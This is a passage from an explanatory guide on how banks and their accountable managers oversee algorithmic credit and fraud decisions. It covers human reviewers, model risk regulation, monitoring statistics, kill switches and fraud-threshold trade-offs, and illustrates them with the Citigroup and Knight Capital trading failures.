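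Suppose those assumptions are right and a system flags 100 payments, 20 of which are scams. Blocking all 100 stops 20 scams and 80 legitimate payments. Sending them to analysts stops 11 scams and about two legitimate payments. The analysts make far fewer mistakes in total, but they let through nine scams that automatic blocking would have stopped. Whether the bank should use analysts depends on the size of the payments and the harm a delay would cause.

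### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Human checks can also fail because a firm designed its warnings badly. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces how a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm created a $444 billion order on 2 May 2022 while trying to sell shares worth $58 million.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value in dollars. Another field should have shown the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, the number they expected, and carried on.

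A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the value of the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

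Further checks removed another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells shares in small portions through the day. Other controls suspended most of those orders once trading began. The trader realised the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10, 14 minutes after the first pop-up. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million.

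The staff who monitored trading did not catch the error either. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

In London, the firm had hard blocks on orders for individual shares but none on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used a basket-level block since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have stopped the entire order. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million.

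The case is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the trader was checking their own order and not an algorithm's decision. It is more useful for deciding which checks to give to people. Rejecting an order more than 7,000 times too large takes no judgement, and a fixed limit would have done it without depending on anyone's attention.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms, and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they do badly. Officials have good reason to worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, so they add a human reviewer, who cannot reliably fix either problem. This eases their worry and the agency keeps using the algorithm. When it causes harm, the reviewer gets the blame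 instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the score. He objects that American judges have often used their discretion to override such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. He argues that if the court doubted the score, it should have examined its quality more closely before letting judges see it.

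He also doubts the usual remedies. In the studies he cites, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use the algorithm better, and sometimes led them to trust it when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted even after training. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm.

There are good replies to parts of this. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Green's own article mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some explanations may also work better than others. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts tested on parole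 decisions decided more fairly after seeing a chart of the AI's overall bias, a pattern they could not have seen in a single file.

Green's advice to improve a flawed algorithm or stop using it also does not help people harmed by the errors that even a good model makes. But he is right that evidence should come before approval. The public does not vote on a bank's models, so the bank's accountable person has to ask for that evidence. If she would approve a model only with human reviewers, she should first find out how many of its errors they catch.

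### Signs of an empty review

It is hard to prove that a particular reviewer deferred too much to a machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that questions such as fairness in hiring may have no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A bank therefore has to look for indirect signs of too much deference, and these are supported more by common sense than by experiments.

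An override rate near zero is one sign that a reviewer may be missing errors. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who has read 5,000 files has seen about 100 errors, and would have corrected about 30 of them even if she caught only 30%. If she has corrected none, either the model is much better than the bank believes or she is not finding its mistakes.

The time reviewers spend on each case can also indicate whether they are checking it properly. A reviewer who closes 400 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift spends about 68 seconds on each, on average. If it takes three minutes to open and read the payslips and bank statements, she cannot have read them for most of the files. But speed alone is weak evidence of poor review, because a good tool can make reviewers both faster and more accurate.

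The bank should also check that reviewers can see the original documents, and use the computer's logs to find out whether they open them.

Asking reviewers how much they rely on the AI is less useful. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much the professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

### Testing reviewers and helping them

A bank can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting test cases among their ordinary work. It might take old applications and introduce faults, such as an income recorded as zero. The test also needs plenty of correct files, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every decision would get a perfect score. The bank has to remove the test files before they trigger a letter or a payment. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors and overturns 10 of 500 correct decisions, she catches 30% of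 errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate, since her true catch rate could be from about 19% to 44%.

Planted cases are a sound way to measure reviewers' performance, but showing reviewers their results may not improve it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. However, when Green and Chen told participants the outcome of each case straight after their prediction, performance did not reliably improve. Monthly figures might work better, because whether a single borrower defaults is partly luck.

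The evidence is stronger for having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the score. The best version that Green and Chen tried had participants make a prediction, see the model's, then predict again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed earlier experiments, found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

A bank can also use independent judgements to choose which files get a second review. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, an underwriter who doesn't see its score is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 21% of files, and those files will contain 80% of the model's errors. The model is wrong in 7.5% of them, compared with 2% overall. To correct more errors than they introduce, a second reviewer who sees only the disagreements must be about 12 times as likely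 to overrule a wrong decision as a right one, rather than 49 times. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a misleading document can fool both the model and the underwriter. The method is also expensive because the underwriter has to assess every file in full, so it suits mortgages better than card payments.

A bank could test whether seeing an AI's verdict sways its staff by copying the design in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), in which 167 security analysts checked a queue of 25 emails for fraud. One group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's verdicts in a queue sorted by them, and a third had the sorted queue but no sign that an AI was involved. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of seeing the verdicts.

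Reviewers also do better when software helps them find the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check whether a court can rule against someone who never responded to a claim. The tool, which gave citations for each requirement, raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by more than 25%. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), analysts at Chinese securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerated their use of AI. Those who received evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster, though only 14 analysts took part. The analysts found evidence on individual claims more useful than a verdict on the whole document. For a loan officer, such evidence would be a link to the payslip behind the income figure.

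There is less evidence on how many cases a reviewer can handle, so a bank should set its limit by testing staff at different workloads. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors when she has 40 files a day and 35% when she has 80, and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions in both cases. If the model errs 2% of the time, it makes 49 correct decisions for every error, so she corrects more errors than she adds only if the percentage of errors she catches is more than 49 times the percentage of correct decisions she overturns. It is 60 times as high at 40 files but only 35 times at 80, where she adds more errors than she corrects. The bank would make fewer mistakes if it gave her 40 files and left the other 40 to the model.

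## Testing, monitoring and stopping the algorithm

Reviewers see only some of an algorithm's decisions and miss many of its mistakes, so customers depend mainly on the algorithm working properly. The accountable person has to know what each model in her business is for, have it independently tested, and approve it on terms she can enforce. She then has to monitor its results, control changes to it, and be able to stop it without stopping the business. Most of this work is part of model risk management, on which regulators have written guidance.

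### What UK and US regulators expect

The main UK text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain large investment firms, but only those with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover insurers or credit unions.

The PRA defines a model broadly, as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output. The output need not be a number, so the definition covers a language model that sorts complaints as well as a credit score. The bank should also consider applying the relevant controls to any set of fixed rules that is complex and has a material effect on business decisions.

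The PRA expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for the bank's system of model risk management. That person might be the chief risk officer, but the head of lending still has to answer for the models her business uses. Each model also needs an "owner", who is accountable for its development, use and performance. The head of lending can be the owner herself or give the job to someone who reports to her.

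In April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, still covers validation, monitoring and model inventories. But the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

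The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as a gradient boosting model that scores loans. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the general expectations for risk management and governance apply to the excluded tools too. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objected that bankers would have to work out for themselves how to control agents.

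The OCC partly answered that objection in November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI.) Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own examination questions and risk tiers for AI in September.

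The PRA's principles are the more useful guide for an accountable person, even in the US. They assign each job to someone, and they apply to models regardless of technology, so a bank does not have to decide whether a product is an "agent" before choosing how to control it.

### The inventory entry and the model's limits

A firm that has listed its algorithms and named someone responsible for each still needs to record how each one should work. The PRA expects an inventory entry to cover the model's purpose, assumptions, known weaknesses, validation findings, outstanding fixes and next validation date. The inventory should include models in development and retired models. It should also show which models feed others, since an error in one income model may affect credit cards and mortgages at once.

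The head of lending can leave most of the inventory entry to her staff, but she should settle the model's purpose and limits herself. If the stated purpose is "approve or refuse unsecured loans of up to £15,000 for individuals who apply online" rather than just "credit decisions", someone can notice when a colleague in debt collection starts using the score to decide which borrowers to call first. The PRA wants the inventory to include a comparison of intended and actual use for this reason. A model that predicts defaults well may be poor at predicting who will respond to a phone call.

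A model's limits also depend on the data developers used to estimate it. The PRA calls the range of that data the model's "operating boundaries". If the data covers only borrowers who earned between £15,000 and £90,000 while interest rates were low, the bank has little evidence about someone who earns £200,000, or about anyone after rates rise sharply. The developers can tell the head of lending where the boundaries are, but she has to decide how to handle applicants outside them, such as whether to send them to an underwriter.

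The bank then ranks its models by importance and complexity, which determines how often and how thoroughly it tests them. The PRA measures importance partly by the number of customers affected, but it also stresses the effect on the bank's solvency and financial performance. A model that freezes 50 accounts a week might therefore rank low, although it could leave 50 people unable to pay their rent. The accountable person can rely on specialists to judge how complex a model is, but she should insist on a higher rank if they have overlooked harm to customers.

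### Validation and approval

Validators examine the reasoning behind the model and the data its developers used, and check that the software does what the design specifies. They also test how well the model predicts outcomes for borrowers whose records the developers did not use, and how much a small change in an input affects its results.

The PRA expects validators at the banks it covers to have separate reporting lines from developers and model owners. The US agencies put less weight on structure and say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review. A validator whose manager earns a bonus from the model's launch has a reason to be lenient, but a separate department can also do superficial work. The head of lending should therefore check who wrote the findings and also read them.

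She can leave the tests and the statistics to the validators, but she should ask what they could not test. She should not influence their choice of tests or shorten their work to meet a launch date, because their report would then no longer be independent.

Approval can come with conditions. If the validators report that only 150 of the borrowers in the development data were self-employed, the bank could let the model decide applications from employees and send self-employed applicants to underwriters until it has more data. It could also cap automated loans at £5,000 for the first three months. The bank should build such conditions into its software, since busy staff may forget one recorded only in meeting minutes. An expiry date is also useful, because the model stops making decisions if nobody renews the approval.

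The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require a US bank to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime. The UK's PRA treats using an unvalidated or unapproved model as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support. In either country, a committee can examine the evidence and recommend a launch, but the accountable person still has to decide whether she is willing to answer for the remaining risk.

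### What to watch once the model is live

Validation shows how a model would have performed on past cases. After launch, the bank has to check whether the model still works, and no single measure is enough.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Decisions that turn out to be wrong | Defaults take months to appear, and refused applicants never get the chance to repay |
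| Drift in inputs | Faulty data, or a change in who applies | The change may be harmless |
| Outcomes by customer group | Harm that an average conceals | Results for small groups vary a lot by chance |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Many customers never complain |
| Overturned appeals | Wrongful refusals, and their causes | Covers only people who appeal |

Drift gives the earliest warning, because the bank can measure it before it knows how any loan turned out. Analysts often use the population stability index. They sort the values of an input, such as income, into bands and compare the share of applications in each band now (a) with the share when they built the model (b):

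PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

The bank's new data supplier left some incomes blank, and the model read them as zero. If the share of applications with zero income rose from 1% to 8%, the population stability index, calculated with two bands (zero and everything else), would be 0.07 × ln(8) + (−0.07) × ln(0.92 / 0.99), or about 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable and anything above 0.25 is a major change, so the index would rate this serious fault as a moderate change. Tracking the share of zero incomes would have shown an eightfold rise. The bank needs such checks for particular faults as well as a general index.

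When the bank monitors outcomes by group, it has to separate real changes from chance. It normally refused 20% of its 400 weekly self-employed applicants. The standard error of that rate, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. A weekly rate more than three standard errors above normal, or over 26%, would seldom occur by chance. The actual rate of 45% would have set off an alarm at that threshold in the first week.

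The same calculation casts doubt on the head of lending's view that a rise in the overall refusal rate from 20% to 22.5% was normal variation. With 4,000 applications a week, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points, so the rise was about four standard errors. A change in the mix of applicants might have explained it, but someone should have checked.

Analysts can calculate these figures and propose thresholds, but the head of lending should set the thresholds that matter most to customers and decide in advance what happens when a result crosses one. Otherwise staff may spend the first week of a failure discussing whether it is serious. The PRA expects someone independent to review the monitoring reports, and wants banks to compare the model's estimates with alternative ones and study the results of overrides. Average performance can hide infrequent events that could cause serious harm,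 and monitoring may cover these too under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it.

### How many decisions to check

A random sample of decisions lets a bank estimate an error rate without waiting for defaults. The rule of thumb of dividing three by the number checked comes from a short calculation. If 1% of decisions are wrong, each case has a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance that n cases are all right is 0.99 to the power n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

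n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The bank therefore needs 299 cases. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, it needs 2,995.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 30%, they will find errors in 0.3% of cases instead of 1%, and the bank must check 998 cases to have the same chance of finding one. A bank that has tested its reviewers with planted errors can use the results of that test to set the sample size.

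Finding one error is also a low standard. A bank that checks 299 cases a week, and whose reviewers miss nothing, should expect about three errors a week when the true rate is 1% and six when it is 2%. If it raises an alarm at seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks when the rate is 1%, but an alarm in only about 39% of weeks when the rate is 2%. The chance of no alarm in the first three weeks at 2% is about 23%.

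Random samples are better at uncovering unfamiliar kinds of error than at quickly detecting a modest decline in the algorithm's performance. A statistician can work out the sample size, but the head of lending has to specify how large a decline she wants to catch and how soon. If she chooses a small sample to save money, she accepts that some faults will go undetected for longer.

### Controlling changes

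A bank's evidence about a model applies to the version it tested. The PRA expects banks to define which changes are material, and to test those by comparing the old and new outputs with what happened. For a model that adjusts itself, the test should also cover changes that have built up over time. Changes can also build up when people make them. Five updates that each raise the refusal rate by half a percentage point could all pass a test with a one-point limit, although together they raise it by 2.5 points. The bank should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one it fully validated.

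The bank should also compare individual decisions made by the old and new versions of the algorithm. Suppose it runs 2,000 old applications through the new version, which approves 20 people the old one refused and refuses 20 people the old one approved. The refusal rate is unchanged, but 40 people have a different result. Someone should read those 40 files before the launch.

The accountable person should approve changes that could alter what happens to customers. She can delegate routine changes, such as moving the model to a new server, provided she has agreed what counts as routine. But routine work can also cause disasters, so a second person should check it.

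### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading software for 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

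Knight's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was complete.

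In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. On the eighth server, the reused setting still activated Power Peg.

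From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market for 212 customer orders it had already filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

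Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average trading speed, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen's figures also fell behind when trading was heavy.

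Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and left its technology team to look for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Going back to the previous version, a natural response to a bad release, made matters worse in this case because the setting had acquired a new meaning. A technician could easily overlook that while losses were mounting. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected.

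Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks continued to use test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It improved the controls on that system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. An accountable person who receives an incident report should ask where else the same kind of failure could happen, because the team that repaired one system may have no reason to check the others.

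### Limits and kill switches in trading

The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010. SEC (2013) describes the Knight case, which ended in a $12 million penalty, as the first enforcement action under the rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed a credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

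In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply. He believed he was certifying the controls themselves and did not notice the wording error. The SEC found the certificate defective because a firm can have processes for building controls without having controls that work. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in a report to him. He could reasonably rely on them for the details of each system, but their signatures were not evidence that anyone had asked what would happen if the router failed.

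EU and UK rules also require a way to stop an algorithm. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, a trading firm must have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. One firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether it needed a single button covering every system. ESMA (2017) called the function essential when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly, but did not read the rule as requiring a single button. In 2026 ESMA published a briefing for national supervisors on how firms govern, test and outsource their trading algorithms.

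Knight needed to stop new orders from going out. Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would have helped little, because the market was filling its orders and the router would have sent more. In trading this fast, automatic limits matter more than a kill switch, because even an alert person takes several seconds to react.

A lender can build a kill switch into a credit model, although neither the PRA's principles nor the US model guidance specifically requires one. A bank that normally refuses 160 loan applications a day could have its system stop issuing refusals after 250 and hold the rest until someone has reviewed them. A daily cap would miss a fault that affected only a small group, so the bank would still need to monitor results by group.

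### Stopping a credit model and carrying on

The head of lending should decide in advance what would justify stopping the model, who may stop it and what replaces it. Staff on duty should be able to stop it without her permission, since a fault may appear while she is asleep. She should approve any restart herself, after someone has explained the cause of the fault and tested the repair. A nervous employee may occasionally stop a model that is working properly and delay some loans for an hour, but this does less harm than weeks of wrongful refusals. Managers have to accept such false alarms without punishing anyone, or staff will wait until they are certain before stopping the model.

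A kill switch is of little use if the business cannot operate without the model. Suppose a bank receives 800 loan applications a day and has eight underwriters who can each assess 40. If it switches off the model, the underwriters can handle only 320, so the queue grows by 480 a day and reaches 2,400 after a five-day week. The bank would need 20 underwriters to keep up. It could instead use a simpler scorecard for clear cases and send the rest to the underwriters, or tell new applicants that decisions will take longer.

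An older version of the model may be the cheapest fallback, but it has to work with today's data and software. The bank should rehearse switching to it on a quiet day with real applications, record how long the switch takes, and check that no applications are lost. It should rehearse again after any major change to the systems around the model. The operations chief can run the exercise, but the head of lending should see the results because only she can decide whether to pay for more underwriters or accept a longer queue.

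She may also be able to restrict the model rather than stop it. The PRA wants banks to consider restrictions, such as prohibiting some uses or allowing the model only under strict controls, when validation or monitoring reveals a serious weakness. Restricting the model suits a fault that the bank understands, but stopping it is safer when nobody knows the cause, because staff cannot tell which customers the fault affects.

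### Models from suppliers

When a bank buys a model, the supplier decides when it changes. The PRA expects the bank to satisfy itself that the model has been validated as strictly as its own models, to monitor performance using its own results, and to check that the supplier's data and assumptions suit its customers. For example, proof that a model predicts defaults among American credit card holders is little evidence that it will work for a British mortgage lender. The US agencies recognise that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but consider that the principles of model risk management still apply.

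A bank can ask its supplier for advance notice of updates and for a version freeze, which is the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. It can then compare the two versions' decisions on old applications, as it would for a change of its own. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and updates it continuously, the bank should keep a fixed set of perhaps 500 invented applications and submit them every day. If the results change when the bank has changed nothing, the supplier has probably changed the model. A language model may respond differently each time to the same application, so the bank would have to submit each one several times and compare how often each answer appears.

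Freezing a model's version gives the institution more time, but only temporarily. The frozen model may miss security fixes and will fit new applicants less well as the economy changes. The supplier will also eventually stop supporting it.

Audit rights allow the bank, or an auditor acting for it, to examine the supplier's records. The most useful records are the test results, the log of changes and the history of incidents at other customers. Large banks can usually negotiate broader audit rights than small ones. A small lender that cannot get these rights may still be able to use the model safely for small loans, with its own monitoring and a low cap, but it has a weak case for letting the model refuse mortgages. The bank's lawyers can negotiate the contract and its validators can assess what the supplier discloses, but the head of lending decides whether the disclosure is sufficient for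 her intended use.

She also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. If the supplier can end the service with three months' notice and the bank would take nine months to buy and validate a replacement, the plan has to cover the remaining six. A fallback scorecard will not help if it depends on data from the same supplier. The bank should keep copies of past applications, scores and outcomes, since it will need them to build or test a replacement.

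### Answering for what the firm cannot inspect

Firms are accountable for the suppliers' models they use, even when they are not allowed to see how those models work. Firms complain about this, and the usual reply is that they chose to use the models. If a bank could avoid responsibility for bad decisions made by a supplier's model, it would also have a reason to prefer suppliers that disclose nothing.

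The complaint also overstates how much inspection would achieve. Even with the full code of a large machine-learning model, a bank would learn most of what it needs by testing the model on cases and comparing its decisions with what happened, which it can do without the code. The bank can also control how many customers the model affects, how large a loan it can approve and how quickly someone can stop it.

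Testing can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a bank that tests 3,000 random cases has about a 26% chance of including an affected one, and it would need almost 30,000 cases for a 95% chance. If the bank tested sensibly and the fault appeared later, missing it in testing is poor evidence of carelessness. A regulator should then ask whether the bank had limited the harm that one bad decision could do, and how soon it acted once it knew about the fault. The supplier may have known about the fault from other customers, which is a good reason to require suppliers to report incidents.

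The argument that a bank is accountable because it chose the model is also weaker when the bank had little choice. All the products a small lender can afford may rely on the same few underlying models. Or the bank's parent company may have signed the contract, in which case whoever signed it should share accountability.

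## Fast fraud blocking, worked from start to finish

A bank's head of payments is accountable for thousands of fraud decisions a day that no employee has approved. He controls them by choosing how suspicious a payment must look before the bank acts, what the bank does then, and how customers can get a mistake corrected.

### Why nobody can approve each payment

When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal needs an answer within a few seconds, and the fraud check gets only a fraction of that time. Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to let customers send instant euro transfers, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds at any hour. An analyst who spent three minutes reviewing a transfer would take 18 times as long as the law allows.

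UK law is looser and normally gives a bank until the end of the next business day to carry out a transfer, as DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) explains. In practice, most transfers arrive within seconds, and customers have come to rely on that speed.

Banks also find it hard to recover stolen money, because criminals quickly move it through other people's accounts. UK fraud losses came to £1.28 billion in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the banking trade body compiles from its members' data. About £703 million of that was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment. The other £576 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making it.

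Banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, and they repaid 88% of eligible losses in the first year. But the criminals usually keep the money, so the banks bear the loss.

### From a score to a response

The fraud system compares each payment with the customer's habits and with known frauds. It may look at the amount, the recipient, the location, the device and whether someone has just changed the password. A model uses these details to estimate the chance that the payment is fraudulent, and the bank chooses one of four responses.

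| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The payment goes through at once | The bank may never recover a missed fraud |
| Challenge | The customer has to confirm the payment, often in an app | The customer may miss the message, or a criminal may talk them into confirming |
| Hold | The payment waits while staff investigate | Unsuitable for a till, and it delays urgent transfers |
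| Block | The bank refuses the payment and may also stop the card | A genuine customer cannot pay |

EU rules on authentication influence how often banks and other payment firms put customers through an extra check. A firm can skip the check on an online card payment of up to €500 if its system rates the payment as low risk and its fraud rate for such payments is no more than 0.01%. If its fraud rate is 0.13%, the limit falls to €100. A firm that lets through more fraud therefore has to check more of its honest customers.

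Challenges can fail honest customers as well as fraud victims. In *DRN-5799890*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, considered a complaint from a Barclays customer. Barclays had texted her to ask whether a payment was genuine and blocked her card when she did not reply. She said she was stranded abroad without money. UK Finance reports that criminals also persuade customers to reveal the one-time passcodes that are supposed to protect them.

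### A day with 10 million payments

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments in a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

If the bank blocks everything the model flags, only about 7% of its blocks stop fraud (800 ÷ 10,799). The other 93% are false positives, or blocks on legitimate payments. The model wrongly flags only one legitimate payment in 1,000, but there are 9,999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. Even if the developers halved the rate of wrong flags to one in 2,000, about 86% of blocks would still be mistakes.

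Reviewing all 10 million payments for one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or a day's work for about 22,000 people. Reviewing only the flagged payments for three minutes each would take about 540 hours, or a day's work for 72 people. A large bank could afford that, but customers would have to wait, reviewers would make mistakes of their own, and none would see the 200 frauds the model missed.

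The example's catch rate is a little higher than that of UK banks, which stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted, according to UK Finance. The rate of wrong flags is harder to check because UK Finance's headline figures leave out the honest payments that banks stopped. When the FCA consulted on payment delays in 2024, a few respondents asked it to collect figures on mistaken delays. It replied that it would first gather data through its ordinary supervision and later consult on permanent reporting.

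A customer who makes 600 payments a year can expect one wrongful block about every 20 months if 0.1% of payments are wrongly blocked, and three a year if 0.5% are.

### Choosing the threshold

The head of payments could set a stricter threshold. Suppose the model would then catch 900 of the 1,000 frauds, but would wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate payments, or 49,995. The bank would stop 39,996 more good payments to catch 100 more frauds, which is about 400 for each. If the average fraud costs £500, the change pays only if the average wrongful block costs less than about £1.25:

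£500 ÷ 400 = £1.25

He needs to see the figures for the extra payments blocked under the stricter threshold, because the overall average is misleading. On average, the bank stops about 56 good payments for each fraud it catches at that threshold, so blocking seems worthwhile as long as a wrongful block costs less than about £9. But only 0.25% of the extra blocks stop fraud. If a wrongful block costs £5, moving to the stricter threshold prevents £50,000 of fraud a day and does about £200,000 of harm to honest customers.

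The break-even cost of a wrongful block also depends on the type of fraud. The average UK card fraud in 2025 was £158, which lowers it from £1.25 to about 40p. The average authorised fraud was about £2,320, which raises it to £5.80. These losses are averages per case, and a case may involve several payments. A bank that uses one threshold for both types will probably block too many card payments or too few transfers. A card threshold that made sense in 2015, when UK Finance put the average card fraud at £410, may also be too strict now.

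To catch the extra frauds without blocking more payments, the bank could keep its original threshold for blocks and challenge the 40,096 payments that only the stricter threshold would flag. If each challenge takes 10p worth of an honest customer's time and the challenges stop 60% of the frauds, they would save £30,000 a day at a cost of about £4,000. They would break even if they stopped only 8% of the frauds. Some customers will miss the message, though. If one honest customer in 50 does, about 800 good payments will fail, which at £5 each adds another £4,000.

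Analysts can estimate all these quantities except the cost of a wrongful block, which is partly a judgement about what the bank owes its customers. The head of payments should make that judgement himself and record it. The bank's accounts are a poor guide to this cost because the customer bears most of it, whereas the bank usually has to pay the refund when it misses a fraud. A bank that considered only its own money would therefore choose too strict a threshold, unless it expected many annoyed customers to leave.

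### What the money leaves out

Most wrongful blocks do little harm because the customer uses another card or tries again, but a few do great harm. If 99% of wrongful blocks cost the customer 50p and 1% cost £200, the average is about £2.50 and the 1% suffer 80% of the harm. Those customers might be tenants whose rent does not arrive, or travellers with only one card.

Two complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service show how this happens. *DRN-4679131* describes a man who had told Barclaycard he was going to Thailand, then found his card blocked when he tried to book his flight home. The online chat staff could not help, his call to the fraud team cut off, and a friend had to help him book. In *DRN-5726415*, a Santander customer complained that repeated blocks had made her miss a job opportunity and spend over £200 on phone calls.

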